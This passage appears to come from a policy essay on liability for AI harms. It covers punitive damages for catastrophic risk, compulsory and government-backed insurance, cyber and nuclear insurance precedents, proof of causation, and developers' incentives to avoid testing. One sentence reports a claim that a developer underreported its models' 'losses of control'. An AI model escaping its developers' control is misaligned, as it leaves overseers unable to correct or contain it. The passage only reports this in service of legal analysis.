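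The awards also have to vary with what the developer does. Suppose juries relied on experts' opinions about advanced AI in general and imposed the same award on careful and careless developers after the same kind of accident. The awards could be right on average and still give a developer no reason to take precautions that reduce only the catastrophic risk.

Trout suspects that the signal from punitive damages would be too noisy to make developers much more careful, and that they might find lawyers a safer investment than precautions. Suppose a $30 million precaution would halve both risks in the first example. It would save the developer $50 million in expected punitive damages, so the developer would buy it. If good lawyers could halve awards on average, the precaution would save only $25 million in punitive damages, and the developer would probably skip it.

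Trout would replace the jury with a regular survey in which experts and developers estimate the risks of training models of various sizes. The government would charge each developer a fee based on the answers. The survey would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents as a group predicted. In theory, each person does best by answering honestly if they expect most of the others to do the same. Developers would have a reason to understate the danger, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee.

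In the first example, a fee of $100 million would replace a 10% chance of paying $1 billion, and the developer would owe it even if no smaller accident happened. This avoids the most serious weakness of Weil's proposal. However, the fee depends on the same disputed probabilities, and experts can all make the same mistake. Trout himself wants more evidence on how well the survey method works.

### What the Constitution allows

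The $1 billion award is 20 times the $50 million in compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court threw out $145 million in punitive damages to a couple whose compensation was $1 million. The Court declined to set a fixed limit, but said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive damages to compensation would satisfy due process. It added that when the compensation is already substantial, punitive damages of the same amount may be the most the Constitution allows.

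A limit of 9 to 1 would cut the award in the first example to $450 million. The developer would then expect to pay $45 million in punitive damages for a risk worth $100 million. At 1 to 1, it would expect to pay $5 million. Weil's clinical trial example exceeds the guideline by more, with punitive damages 200 times the compensation.

This conflict is built into the formula. Leaving the elasticities aside, the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages is N ÷ CT, the expected catastrophic harm divided by the expected payable harm. Weil believes most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes, which would usually put the ratio above 1. A single-digit limit would cut punitive damages most for the developers whose catastrophic risks are greatest relative to their ordinary ones.

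Weil points out that some precedents support high ratios of punitive to compensatory damages. In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions if it had succeeded. The Court's reasoning resembles Weil's about near misses.

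But the potential loss in *TXO* was the plaintiff's own. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), brought by a smoker's widow, the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the lawsuit. The jury may consider the danger to others only in judging how reprehensible the conduct was. Nearly all the harm from a $10 trillion catastrophe would fall on people other than the plaintiffs, so this restriction is probably a bigger obstacle to Weil's proposal than the ratio. It is also a problem for Polinsky and Shavell's rule, which multiplies damages to make the injurer pay for harm to victims who didn't sue.

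Another obstacle is that state courts generally require proof of malice or recklessness, which Weil expects plaintiffs will rarely be able to provide. He argues that this requirement doesn't suit deterrence, because a developer would pay too little for a catastrophe whether or not it acted maliciously. State courts could abolish the requirement and allow punitive damages for risks that never materialised. But Weil told AXRP that it would be strange to do this only for AI, and Trout objects that the change would affect all of tort law.

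### What needs a legislature

Weil would prefer that legislatures authorize these punitive damages, although he thinks that courts have the power to allow them and that lawyers should ask for them. A statute could drop the malice requirement, announce the rule before the first accident, and bind juries to a particular formula, which he doubts judges would do on their own. It couldn't override the Supreme Court's reading of the Constitution, but Weil hopes it would make a difference. One of the Court's concerns is that companies have fair notice of the penalties they face, and a published law would provide it.

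Some parts of Weil's plan need legislation. Courts can't make developers buy insurance, and he says they would also need a statute to divert part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. Without such a fund, each of the 100 patients would keep $20 million for a $100,000 injury.

Legislatures would probably also have to change how the law values death. When someone dies, the estate can usually sue for losses the person suffered before death, and relatives can sue for their own losses. In almost every state, nobody can sue for what the life was worth to the person who died. Weil told AXRP that under these rules the damages for a quick and painless human extinction would be zero, since there would be no medical bills and no surviving relatives. He doesn't expect a court that accepted the rest of his argument to apply them so literally, but he worries that courts will undervalue deaths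 in general.

American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million. At that rate, eight billion lives are worth $80,000 trillion, so even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has an expected cost of $80 billion. Weil gives the example of a company with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and a 50% chance of making $100 billion. The gamble is worth $50 billion to the company, which is less than its $80 billion expected cost to the world. If there were a 10% chance of a related accident, punitive damages under the formula would be $800 billion, nearly as much as investors valued OpenAI at in March 2026.

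Weil told AXRP that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue, and that what politicians call tort reform nearly always makes it harder. He thinks AI might be an exception if the public becomes alarmed enough to consider banning the most capable systems, because making companies pay for the risks they create would then look like the moderate option. He wants the proposal to be ready if that happens. He was still promoting it in February 2026, according to Harvard College's notice of a talk he gave there.

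## Compulsory insurance and what insurers do with it

Punitive damages deter only developers that can pay them, so Weil also wants legislatures to require developers to carry liability insurance. Developers would pay a yearly premium, and insurers would cover the damages they might later owe. Developers would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe every year, even if it never happens or happens after the current managers have left.

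### From a possible judgment to a yearly bill

Ramakrishnan's developer had $5 billion in assets and a choice of safety regimes. Suppose the accident it risks would do $10 billion of harm, not $200 billion, and the law makes the developer strictly liable. The table shows the developer's expected costs, including precautions, without insurance and with a policy for the full $10 billion. A risk-based premium equals the insurer's expected payout under the regime the developer has adopted. A flat premium is $200 million under any regime. The figures leave out the insurer's own costs and profit.

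| Safety regime | Cost | No insurance | Premium set by risk | Flat premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| Basic | $10 million | $60 million | $110 million | $210 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | $75 million | $100 million | $250 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | $205 million | $210 million | $400 million |

Without insurance, the developer picks the basic regime because it can't lose more than $5 billion. With a premium set by risk, it pays for all the expected harm and picks the advanced regime, which is also the cheapest for society. But insurance raises the developer's cost from $60 million to $100 million, so it won't buy the policy voluntarily. Trout concludes that the law needs to require companies in this position to buy insurance.

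With a flat premium, the developer takes no precautions. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take less care to avoid a loss that someone else will pay for. Precautions and expected harm together cost society $200 million under the flat premium, compared with $110 million if the developer had no insurance, so a badly priced policy can be worse than none.

Insurers can limit moral hazard by inspecting a policyholder, raising its premium after a claim, or refusing to cover it until it adopts certain safety practices. They can also make it pay the first part of any loss, called a deductible. With a $2 billion deductible, the developer paying the flat premium would at least adopt the basic regime. Monitoring can help too. Trout cites an American study of drivers who let their insurers track their driving in return for a possible discount. They were already safer than average,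 and became 30% safer.

Weil would make the required cover rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. In a hypothetical example, the law requires $1 billion of cover for a model that writes ordinary software and $20 billion for one that can break into a power company's network by itself. If each policy has a 0.5% chance of paying out in full in a year, the premiums are $5 million and $100 million. A developer that expects the hacking ability to earn less than the extra $95 million a year would do better to leave it out.

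Insurance also adds a second estimate of the harm. In the earlier example, five developers disagreed about the harm from a release worth $80 million. If an insurer with the correct estimate had charged each of them $100 million, none would have gone ahead. But if several insurers compete, a developer will tend to buy from the one with the lowest estimate, which may be as wrong as the developer's own.

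All of this depends on how much liability companies face. The *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) suggested that encouraging insurance might make companies bear the costs they impose on others. Weil and Arnold (2025) replied that insurance alone would not do this. A company that doesn't expect to pay for other people's injuries has no reason to insure against them. Requiring it to buy a policy doesn't help much, because the insurer will charge only for the claims it expects to pay. The payments agent described earlier did $10 million of harm but cost its developer only $4 million, and an insurer would have based the premium on the $4 million.

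### What insurers were offering in 2026

Insurers that can't measure risk tend to attract the riskiest customers, a problem called adverse selection. Suppose ten careful companies each expect $1 million of losses a year and ten careless ones each expect $5 million. An insurer that can't tell them apart charges everyone $3 million. The careful companies drop out, and the insurer has to raise its price to $5 million. Compulsory insurance would keep the careful companies in, but they would pay $3 million for a $1 million risk, and being careful would not lower their premiums.

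Most business policies now in force don't mention AI, and insurers generally accept that these policies cover it. That may soon change, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. More than 60 insurers asked state regulators in 2026 for permission to exclude AI from their policies, and regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. The companies seeking exclusions include Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which could apply even if the defendant had not used AI. AIG says it has no plans to use its exclusion, so these filings suggest what insurers may do at the next renewal more than what they refuse to cover today.

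Specialist insurers are starting to fill the gap on a small scale. Munich Re pays if an AI system makes more errors than the policy allows. Armilla covers false or inaccurate output and regulatory violations, up to $25 million per customer. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, offers up to $50 million in coverage.

A frontier developer needs much more than that. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. The full $300 million is a fifth of the $1.5 billion copyright settlement that Anthropic agreed to and is paying from its own funds, and 0.15% of a $200 billion catastrophe. Trout adds that existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, so they leave out many of the disasters people most fear.

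Insurers told Trout that they might sell a developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the policy limit. Ordinary cyber insurance costs 0.05% to 0.5%. Ignoring expenses, an insurer charging 10% would break even if it paid out the whole policy once a decade. Trout expects few insurers to offer cover above about $500 million.

Insurers are cautious partly because they know little about how their customers use AI, and partly because many customers depend on the same few models. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 businesses policies of $1 million each, and each business has a 1% chance of a total loss in a year. If the losses are independent, claims average $100 million a year and hardly ever exceed $130 million. If all the businesses use one model and a single flaw in it would cause all the losses at once, claims still average $100 million,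 but in one year out of a hundred they total $10 billion. CSIS quotes an executive at the insurance broker Aon who says insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

### What happened with cyber insurance

Insurers have covered a similar risk, computer attacks, since the late 1990s. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that in more than two decades insurers did little to make their customers more secure.

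The insurers had trouble measuring security. They relied on long questionnaires, which might ask whether a company used encryption or multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password). Insurers often couldn't tell from the answers whether the company had set these up properly. They would have learned more from closer inspections, but customers disliked those and could go to a competitor with an easier form. So insurers mostly set premiums by a customer's revenue and industry, much like the flat premium in the table.

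Cyber insurers also lacked data on attacks. American law required companies to report thefts of personal data but not most other attacks, and companies kept quiet about those to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Early policies therefore covered mainly data breaches. When insurers built up their own records, attackers changed their methods. In 2019 and 2020, claims for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, rose so sharply that insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

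Many insurers required safeguards such as firewalls, encryption and multi-factor authentication, but they had little evidence about which worked best. Their own claims files often lacked a record of which safeguards a customer had in place when an attack succeeded. This was partly because insurers supplied lawyers to oversee investigations, and the lawyers sometimes kept findings out of the record in case a plaintiff used them in court. That reduced the customer's liability but made it harder to learn from the attack. Insurers also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which Schwarcz and Wolff think may have helped finance further attacks, according to CSIS's summary of their longer study.

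They expect AI to be even harder. Few people at insurers can audit a model, experts agree on little beyond broad ideas such as testing and audits, and many AI incidents never become public. A victim of a cyberattack may not know that the attacker used AI. They see self-driving cars as an exception, because crashes are visible and frequent enough for insurers to study.

The Institute for Law & AI, which published this argument, also republished a reply, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026). Trout agrees that insurance won't work well without help from policymakers but thinks cyber insurance's record has improved. Insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously for weaknesses instead of relying only on yearly questionnaires, and they have largely agreed on certain required safeguards, including multi-factor authentication. AI may also be easier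 to examine than some earlier technologies, since an insurer can cheaply test a model by trying to make it misbehave, which nobody can do with a working nuclear reactor. Trout has a stake in the matter, though he says he finished the research before joining his present employer, which did not fund it.

Trout also points out that cyber insurers make money. In 2017, the NotPetya cyberattack cost insurers worldwide about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only about 32 cents in claims for each dollar of premiums. This is good evidence that they can set their overall prices high enough, though they also limit their losses by excluding many catastrophes. Their profits aren't evidence that their customers became safer, and he grants that they are only weak evidence that insurers charge each customer the right price.

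He argues more convincingly that crude premiums can still be useful. A premium based on a developer's size rises as the developer sells more, whatever precautions it takes. If putting a model in more products would earn $100 million but add $120 million to the premium, the developer will hold back. Schwarcz and Wolff focus mainly on how carefully companies act, and he focuses on how much they do, so they can both be right. If AI insurers repeat the cyber insurers' early practices, they will probably do more to limit the scale of deployment than to make it safer.

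### When insurers do reduce risk

In his longer article, Trout asks why insurers have succeeded in some industries and failed in others. He finds that insurers have most to contribute when companies take too little care, for example because they can't pay for a disaster, are racing one another, or are too optimistic. Insurers are more likely to act on this if they have a few large customers, specialise in one industry, and don't fear that a competitor will take a customer they have just made safer. People in the industry told him that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones.

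American nuclear power fits this description. A pool called American Nuclear Insurers covers accidents that harm the public. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adds a surcharge to the premium based on what the inspectors find. Its ratings tend to agree with the government regulator's reports. A 1981 study inferred from the premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of reactor operation. A government report had estimated once in 20,000 years, and a 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

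Insurers did much worse with terrorism. Before September 2001, they commonly covered it in ordinary business policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and afterwards Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Trout argues that this happened because insurers cope fairly well with a danger they know about but can't measure precisely, and badly with one they haven't considered. He therefore proposes that governments and insurers work through possible AI disasters together. That would help with the disasters they thought of, but a new kind of model might fail in a way nobody had listed.

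He wants a law that applies only to the few developers at the frontier and requires a minimum of about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, such as attacks with biological weapons or the failure of a power grid. Insurers could not exclude these catastrophes. Developers could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because it would have little independence to refuse what the parent wanted. Google and Microsoft already use captives for other risks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered them for AI.

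Since ordinary insurers probably wouldn't sell such policies, Trout would first encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Mutuals have a good safety record because members pay for one another's accidents and so monitor one another. If the developers refused, the government could force existing insurers to form a pool like the nuclear one. A mutual with five or six members can't spread a catastrophic loss very far, and Trout accepts that pooling doesn't work well for such risks. He mainly wants an institution that has money at stake and the expertise to monitor developers.

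He prefers strict liability for these catastrophes. Under negligence, an insurer that covers the whole industry might avoid paying for safety research, because a better industry standard would make its less careful customers liable.

The $2 billion figure looks small compared with the possible harm. If the catastrophe would do $200 billion of harm, as in the original example, the developer's own $5 billion and a $2 billion policy put $7 billion at stake, which is less than the $8 billion needed for it to adopt the advanced regime. Even the commercial maximum of about $20 billion would lead it to adopt that regime but not a safer one.

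### Losses too large for any insurer

Weil's example in Noema is an AI system that kills a million people. At $10 million per life, the harm would be $10 trillion. All American property and liability insurers together have about $1.1 trillion available to absorb losses, so they could not pay for it even if they had no other claims.

The United States dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Electricity companies wouldn't build reactors without affordable insurance, and private insurers wouldn't offer enough. Each plant must now carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of every US reactor must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, in instalments of about $25 million a year. With around 95 reactors, the insurance and contributions together provide about $16 billion. The operators'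 liability ends there, and Congress decides whether to provide more.

At first the government covered up to $500 million above the private insurance and charged the operators a fee. Contributions from the industry later replaced most of this coverage. The contributions give each operator a reason to care about safety at other companies' plants, but an operator whose own reactor fails owes no more per reactor than the others do. Nobody in the industry pays for harm beyond the limit, which only the largest accidents would exceed.

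CSIS thinks Congress should prepare something similar for AI but sees that AI accidents would be harder to define than nuclear ones. There are about a hundred reactors, all in known places, and an accident at one is easy to identify. A flaw in a popular model could cause losses in thousands of businesses at once, and officials would have to decide which losses belonged to the same event. This is a serious problem for insuring businesses that use AI, but less so for insuring developers, because there are fewer frontier developers than reactors. Victims would still have to trace their losses to the right model.

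Under Trout's proposal, the government is the insurer of last resort and covers losses above the private insurers' limit. Suppose private insurers cover the first $20 billion of the $200 billion catastrophe and the government covers the other $180 billion. A fair yearly fee for the government's cover is $900 million under the advanced regime, which leaves a 0.5% risk, and $180 million under the comprehensive regime, which leaves 0.1%. The developer would save $720 million in fees by spending another $150 million on safety. If the government provided the same cover for free, the developer would have no such reason to improve.

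Trout acknowledges that for a risk such as human extinction, the fee would really be a tax, which the government could spend on safety research. But the fee has to vary with the developer's own precautions. The American fund for cleaning up oil spills gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel, and Trout says such funds do nothing to encourage care.

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) develops the idea of making competitors pay any damages that a bankrupt developer can't. A formula would set each company's share according to how risky it was, using measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. States already use a similar arrangement when an insurance company fails and the surviving insurers pay its customers' claims.

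In the $200 billion example, the developer pays $5 billion and its competitors owe $195 billion. Moving from the basic to the comprehensive regime would cost the developer another $190 million and lower the risk from 1% to 0.1%. This would save its competitors about $1.76 billion in expected payments, assuming they could pay in full, so they would gain even if they covered the entire $190 million. Friedman hopes competitors would inspect one another, share safety tools and agree on common standards, and suggests an exemption from antitrust law to allow this cooperation.

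The companies might not cooperate so readily. Each would prefer to leave the inspecting to the others, and none would want a competitor's engineers looking through its research. The measures in the formula also depend more on a company's size than on its care, so a company that spent heavily on safety might owe as much as a careless one of the same size. A disaster could frighten customers and investors away from every AI company at once, just when the surviving companies had to raise $195 billion.

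Moral hazard is a smaller problem if the competitors pay only after the responsible company has lost everything. But Friedman would consider exceptions, for example if the failing company was close to an important safety discovery. Any company that expected to qualify for an exception would have less to fear from causing a catastrophe. Like ordinary insurance, the scheme also has no effect unless courts hold the responsible company liable.

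### Paying twice for the same injury

Many legal scholars favour strict liability because AI systems will often be too opaque for victims to prove carelessness or a defect. These scholars expect liability insurance to compensate the victims. Geistfeld objects that many victims already have insurance, such as health insurance, and that customers also pay for the developer's policy through higher prices.

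Suppose the customers of an AI health adviser suffer injuries that cost $10 million a year to treat, and their health insurers pay. Under negligence, few victims can prove their case, so the developer's insurer pays only $2 million in damages. Under strict liability, the developer takes more care and the cost of injuries falls to $8 million, but its insurer now pays damages for all of them. If lawyers and administration add 50 cents to each dollar of damages, the extra $6 million raises the developer's prices by $9 million. The customers save $2 million in medical costs and receive another $6 million in damages for bills their health insurers have already paid. They end up $1 million worse off, even though the product is safer.

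Geistfeld argues that strict liability can harm the people it is meant to protect if the extra insurance costs more than the extra safety is worth. The size of the problem depends on how the two kinds of insurance interact. If the health insurers could claim the $6 million and reduced their premiums to match, customers wouldn't pay for duplicate cover, but they would still pay for the lawyers and administration.

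The objection is strongest for ordinary injuries among a developer's own customers. Someone whose computer is destroyed by an escaped worm may have no insurance for the loss, particularly if insurers keep excluding AI. That person also doesn't buy the developer's product, so other people pay for the compensation through higher prices.

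## Liability, proof of causation and the evidence developers gather

Developers and their insurers pay only for harm that victims can trace to them. A business that loses its files in a cyberattack may never learn whether the attacker used an AI model, let alone which one. If it sues for negligence, it must also show that the developer's carelessness caused its loss. The best evidence on both points is often in the developer's own tests and records, but the prospect of lawsuits can make developers reluctant to run those tests or keep those records.

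### Linking the injury to the model and to the carelessness

Suppose a model gives a user harmful medical advice after its developer carelessly skipped some safety tests. The user has to show that the advice caused his injury, and a saved conversation will help with that. He also has to show that running the tests would have prevented the injury, perhaps because the developer would have held the model back or added safeguards.

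Weil thinks victims will often be unable to prove that a developer's failure to do more testing caused their injury. Nobody can trace a model's bad advice through its inner workings, so it is hard to say whether more testing would have revealed the problem. He sees this as a reason for strict liability, under which the victim has to prove only that the model caused the injury.

The usual standard of proof adds to the difficulty. Suppose a flaw will do $10 million of harm, and a $1 million test has a 40% chance of finding it in time. The test is worth buying because it prevents $4 million of harm on average. But if the developer skips it, victims can't prove that the test would more likely than not have prevented their injuries, and a court that required this proof would award them nothing. A strictly liable developer would buy the test because it would reduce expected damages by $4 million.

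Ramakrishnan replies that courts have dealt with problems like this before. In negligence cases about car design, they look at the manufacturer's policies, its decision to release the car and the car's fatality rate. They can do the same with AI, and they do not need to understand a model's inner workings, just as they do not need to understand a careless driver's brain.

He also points out that courts often relax the ordinary rules of proof when those rules would shut out a class of people with plausible claims. A person injured by a product with no warning label can rarely prove that she would have read and obeyed one, so many courts presume that she would have. Asbestos victims with cancer would have found it very hard to prove their cases against any particular manufacturer, so courts radically loosened what they had to prove. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California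 Supreme Court let women harmed by DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, seek damages from its manufacturers in proportion to each one's market share.

Strong evidence of carelessness also helps a plaintiff with causation. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain made no attempt to rescue a sailor who had fallen overboard and had last been seen more than five hours earlier. The sailor may already have drowned, but the court ordered the shipowner to pay in full. Juries can easily be lenient about causation because they usually give a single verdict on the whole case. Ramakrishnan tentatively suggests that judges might be less lenient under strict liability because they would hear less about the defendant's conduct.

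These cases make it unlikely that victims would lose just because models are opaque, but they are less help in linking an injury to a model in the first place. Asbestos and DES victims knew which substance had hurt them and could list its makers. The victim of a cyberattack may have no such list, and market shares are a poor guide to which model a criminal chose. Even when the model is known, its effect may be unclear. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, brought by the family of a teenager who killed himself after talking to ChatGPT, the company says he was already mentally ill, and the saved conversations can't show what he would have done without them.

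The leniency also came late for many victims, since companies had sold asbestos for decades before courts loosened the rules. A developer deciding today whether to pay for a test can't know how lenient a future judge will be.

### When a developer is better off not knowing

Chemical manufacturers faced a similar choice. *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Toxic Ignorance* (1997) found that the simplest safety facts were missing for most of the important chemicals.

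Wagner, a law professor, blamed this partly on the rules of causation. Someone who develops cancer decades after exposure to a chemical needs scientific research to show that the chemical can cause it. The manufacturer is best placed to do this research, but if it doesn't, probably nobody else will, and it can generally avoid liability. If it does the research and finds a danger, it has supplied the evidence for lawsuits that could ruin it. Even exemplary testing doesn't reliably protect it from being sued.

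Wagner distinguished questions that nobody can answer from answerable ones that nobody has paid to research. To show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, a laboratory would need to feed it to three million animals and compare them with another three million. The three million catastrophe-free releases mentioned earlier come from the same arithmetic. No manufacturer can run a study that large, but manufacturers can run basic safety tests. She objected that courts made victims supply the missing evidence for both kinds of question.

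Shavell was more optimistic about strict liability in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). His model is about someone who doesn't know how much harm an activity might do but can find out before deciding how careful to be. Bajtelsmit and Thistle summarise and extend the model in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (2014).

Suppose a company is about to launch a companion chatbot and thinks there is a 10% chance that long conversations with it worsen some users' mental illness. If they do, the chatbot will cause $100 million of harm; otherwise, it will cause none. Safeguards costing $20 million in lost revenue would prevent 90% of the harm. A $2 million study would show whether the conversations have this effect.

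Without the study, the safeguards aren't worthwhile, because they cost $20 million and prevent only $9 million of harm on average. Going without them leaves an expected cost of $10 million. With the study, the company installs safeguards only if they are needed, and the expected cost falls to $5 million. The study accounts for $2 million of that, and the other $3 million comes from the 10% chance that the company spends $20 million on safeguards and $10 million of harm remains. A strictly liable company that pays for all the harm bears these same totals, so it commissions the study. This is Shavell's result that strict liability leads to the right amount of investigation as well as care.

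Under negligence, he found, the outcome depends on how the court judges the company. If the court asks only whether the company acted sensibly given what it knew, skipping the safeguards was sensible, so the company owes nothing and has no reason to pay for the study. If the court judges the company by the true danger, the company expects to pay $10 million without the study but spend only $4 million with it, because a company with safeguards has taken reasonable care and owes nothing for the remaining harm. It would pay up to $8 million for a study worth only $7 million to society. Louis Kaplow and Shavell showed in another paper that negligence can encourage too much investigation for this reason.

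Shavell is optimistic and Wagner pessimistic because they assume different things about proof. In the calculation for strict liability, the company pays for the harm whether or not anyone has studied it. Suppose instead that victims could prove only 10% of the harm without the study but all of it with the study. The company would expect to pay $1 million without the study and $5 million with it, so it wouldn't do the study, and society would bear an extra $5 million in expected costs. If the chatbot were already on sale and might have done $50 million of harm, earlier victims could use the study too, which would add another $4.5 million to the expected cost of doing it.

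Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability makes evidence of causation even more dangerous to a company, because victims don't also have to prove carelessness. But evidence that a company knew about a risk can lead to punitive damages under either strict liability or negligence, and it tends to make juries award more for pain and suffering. So switching to strict liability wouldn't remove the incentive to stay ignorant.

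Insurance can also discourage companies from investigating their risks. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a cautious company may prefer to insure against an unknown danger at an average price than to risk finding out that it is unusually dangerous and having to pay much more. This probably matters less to the largest developers, which can absorb an unexpected cost, than to a startup with one product.

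The comparison with chemicals fits only some AI harms. Wagner's argument is about injuries that appear years later and could have many causes. She makes exceptions for harms that appear immediately and for rare diseases linked to one substance. A payments agent that sends money to the wrong account causes immediate harm. A chatbot that gradually makes millions of users a little more anxious would be more like a toxic chemical, and its developer would have more to gain from not studying the effect.

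AI developers also test their models a good deal and publish many of the results, despite the risk of liability. They have other reasons to test, including customers, their own researchers' worries and, recently, some state transparency laws. The evidence so far suggests they are more reluctant to disclose than to test. If California is right, OpenAI publicly reported only about a third of its losses of control, though we can't tell how much of the underreporting came from fear of lawsuits and how much from fear of bad publicity.

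### Releases that victims can't trace

A developer can also make evidence scarcer by publishing a model's weights, the numbers learned in training. A developer that hosts the model on its own servers can keep records of what customers do with it, but once the weights are published, anyone can run a copy privately. Ramakrishnan points out that publishing weights makes misuse more likely and also harder to trace, because the victims of a cyberattack will struggle to show which model the attacker used.

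The table uses invented numbers. It assumes that a jury would consider the hosted release careful and the open release careless.

| Release | Expected harm from misuse | Share victims can trace | Expected liability, strict | Expected liability, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | $10 million | 80% | $8 million | $0 |
| Open weights | $30 million | 10% | $3 million | $3 million |

Under strict liability, publishing the weights saves the developer $5 million in expected damages, although it adds $20 million of harm. Under negligence, publishing them costs the developer $3 million in expected damages, because a careful hosted release would have cost it nothing. Ramakrishnan counts this in favour of negligence, because a developer that pays regardless of fault has a reason to pick the release whose harm is hardest to trace back to it. Under negligence, it also has to consider that the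 riskier choice may look careless.

The advantage is small, though. If the open release would earn an extra $4 million, the developer will publish the weights under either rule. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing if the jury thinks publication was reasonable. That may sometimes be the right result, since a model that finds weaknesses in software also helps defenders. But when publication does more harm than good, negligence corrects the developer's incentive only as far as victims can trace the harm.

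### What lawsuits bring to light

Lawsuits also produce evidence, because American courts can make a defendant hand over internal emails, test results and other documents through a process called discovery. Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira argued in 2022 that negligence is particularly good at bringing out such information, because plaintiffs have to investigate how the company behaved. Lando, in *Two Advantages of the Negligence Rule*, uses a dog bite to show how strict liability differs. The victim gets the same compensation whether or not the dog was on a leash, so he has no reason to mention the leash.

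The information can be useful to people outside the case. Ramakrishnan cites evidence that lawyers investigating car accidents have helped start safety recalls, and studies that found companies were deterred more by damage to their reputation than by the money they had to pay. In *Tort Law as a Public Good*, Hemel (2016) argues that the tort system produces information about how to avoid accidents, and that this is a benefit in its own right. He thinks courts have some advantages over other institutions in producing it, because the two sides check each other's claims and interest groups have less influence.

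The first chatbot lawsuits contain the kind of detail that Jacob and Shapira have in mind. The Raine complaint alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o into a week so it could launch the model a day before Google's rival product, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. These claims are unproven, but the lawsuits put more pressure on OpenAI to answer them.

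Ramakrishnan argues that plaintiffs would probably look for such evidence under strict liability too, because signs of serious wrongdoing increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. He also thinks it is unfair to make an injured person with a strong case prove more than necessary just so the public can learn from it.

A company can use good test results in its defence. OpenAI answered the Raine suit by saying that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that careful safety records help responsible developers. It cites research on nuclear power in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough records of how a company manages risk can substantially reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get.

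This incentive is real, but it applies mainly to tests that a developer expects to pass, or to dangers it can afford to fix. If a test reveals a danger and the company ignores it, the result is among the best evidence a plaintiff could have. The nuclear comparison is also less encouraging than it looks, because governments license and inspect reactors. Even with that oversight, a study of Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, cited by Kierans and colleagues, found "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'" behind formal compliance.

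### Making ignorance expensive

Ramakrishnan discusses several laws that might weaken the incentive to stay ignorant. The simplest would increase damages when a developer loses a case and had failed to discover or disclose the incident, or to take reasonable steps to do so. But a victim must win before the extra damages apply. In the chatbot example, doubling the damages raises the company's expected cost of ignorance from $1 million to $2 million, still well below the $5 million cost of investigating. The total award would have to be more than five times the compensation to change the company's decision, or more than 50 times if victims could prove only 1% of the harm without the study.

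Another law would add damages if the developer had not hired competent, independent evaluators to look for the danger. Independent evaluators may be hard to find. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of the big laboratories founded many of the leading testing organisations, and that some of these experts may still own shares in the companies they evaluate. The organisations also depend on developers' permission to examine their models. Injured people will have the same difficulty finding independent expert witnesses.

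A legislature could also make directors and senior executives pay personally after a catastrophe if their company hadn't used independent evaluators. Few people could pay much of a $200 billion loss, but the threat of losing everything they own might still make them more careful. Insurance would weaken that threat. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite a study that found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors, the board members who don't work for the company, had to pay damages with their own money. The law would probably need to stop insurers and the company from paying for the directors and executives.

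Ramakrishnan would consider similar penalties for a developer that left out a precaution that a comparable company used. The penalties would apply only if the developer had wrongfully caused a catastrophe that the missing precaution might plausibly have prevented, so victims would still have to prove their case first. The rule would encourage developers to copy one another's best practices, but it wouldn't help with dangers that none of them had investigated.

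*When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2022) proposes using tort law to make companies disclose what they know and investigate what they have chosen not to know. Wagner builds on fellow law professor Alexandra Lahav's proposal for a "knowledge remedy". The remedy addresses the missing evidence of causation, rather than making companies pay more for ignorance in the few cases victims can already win.

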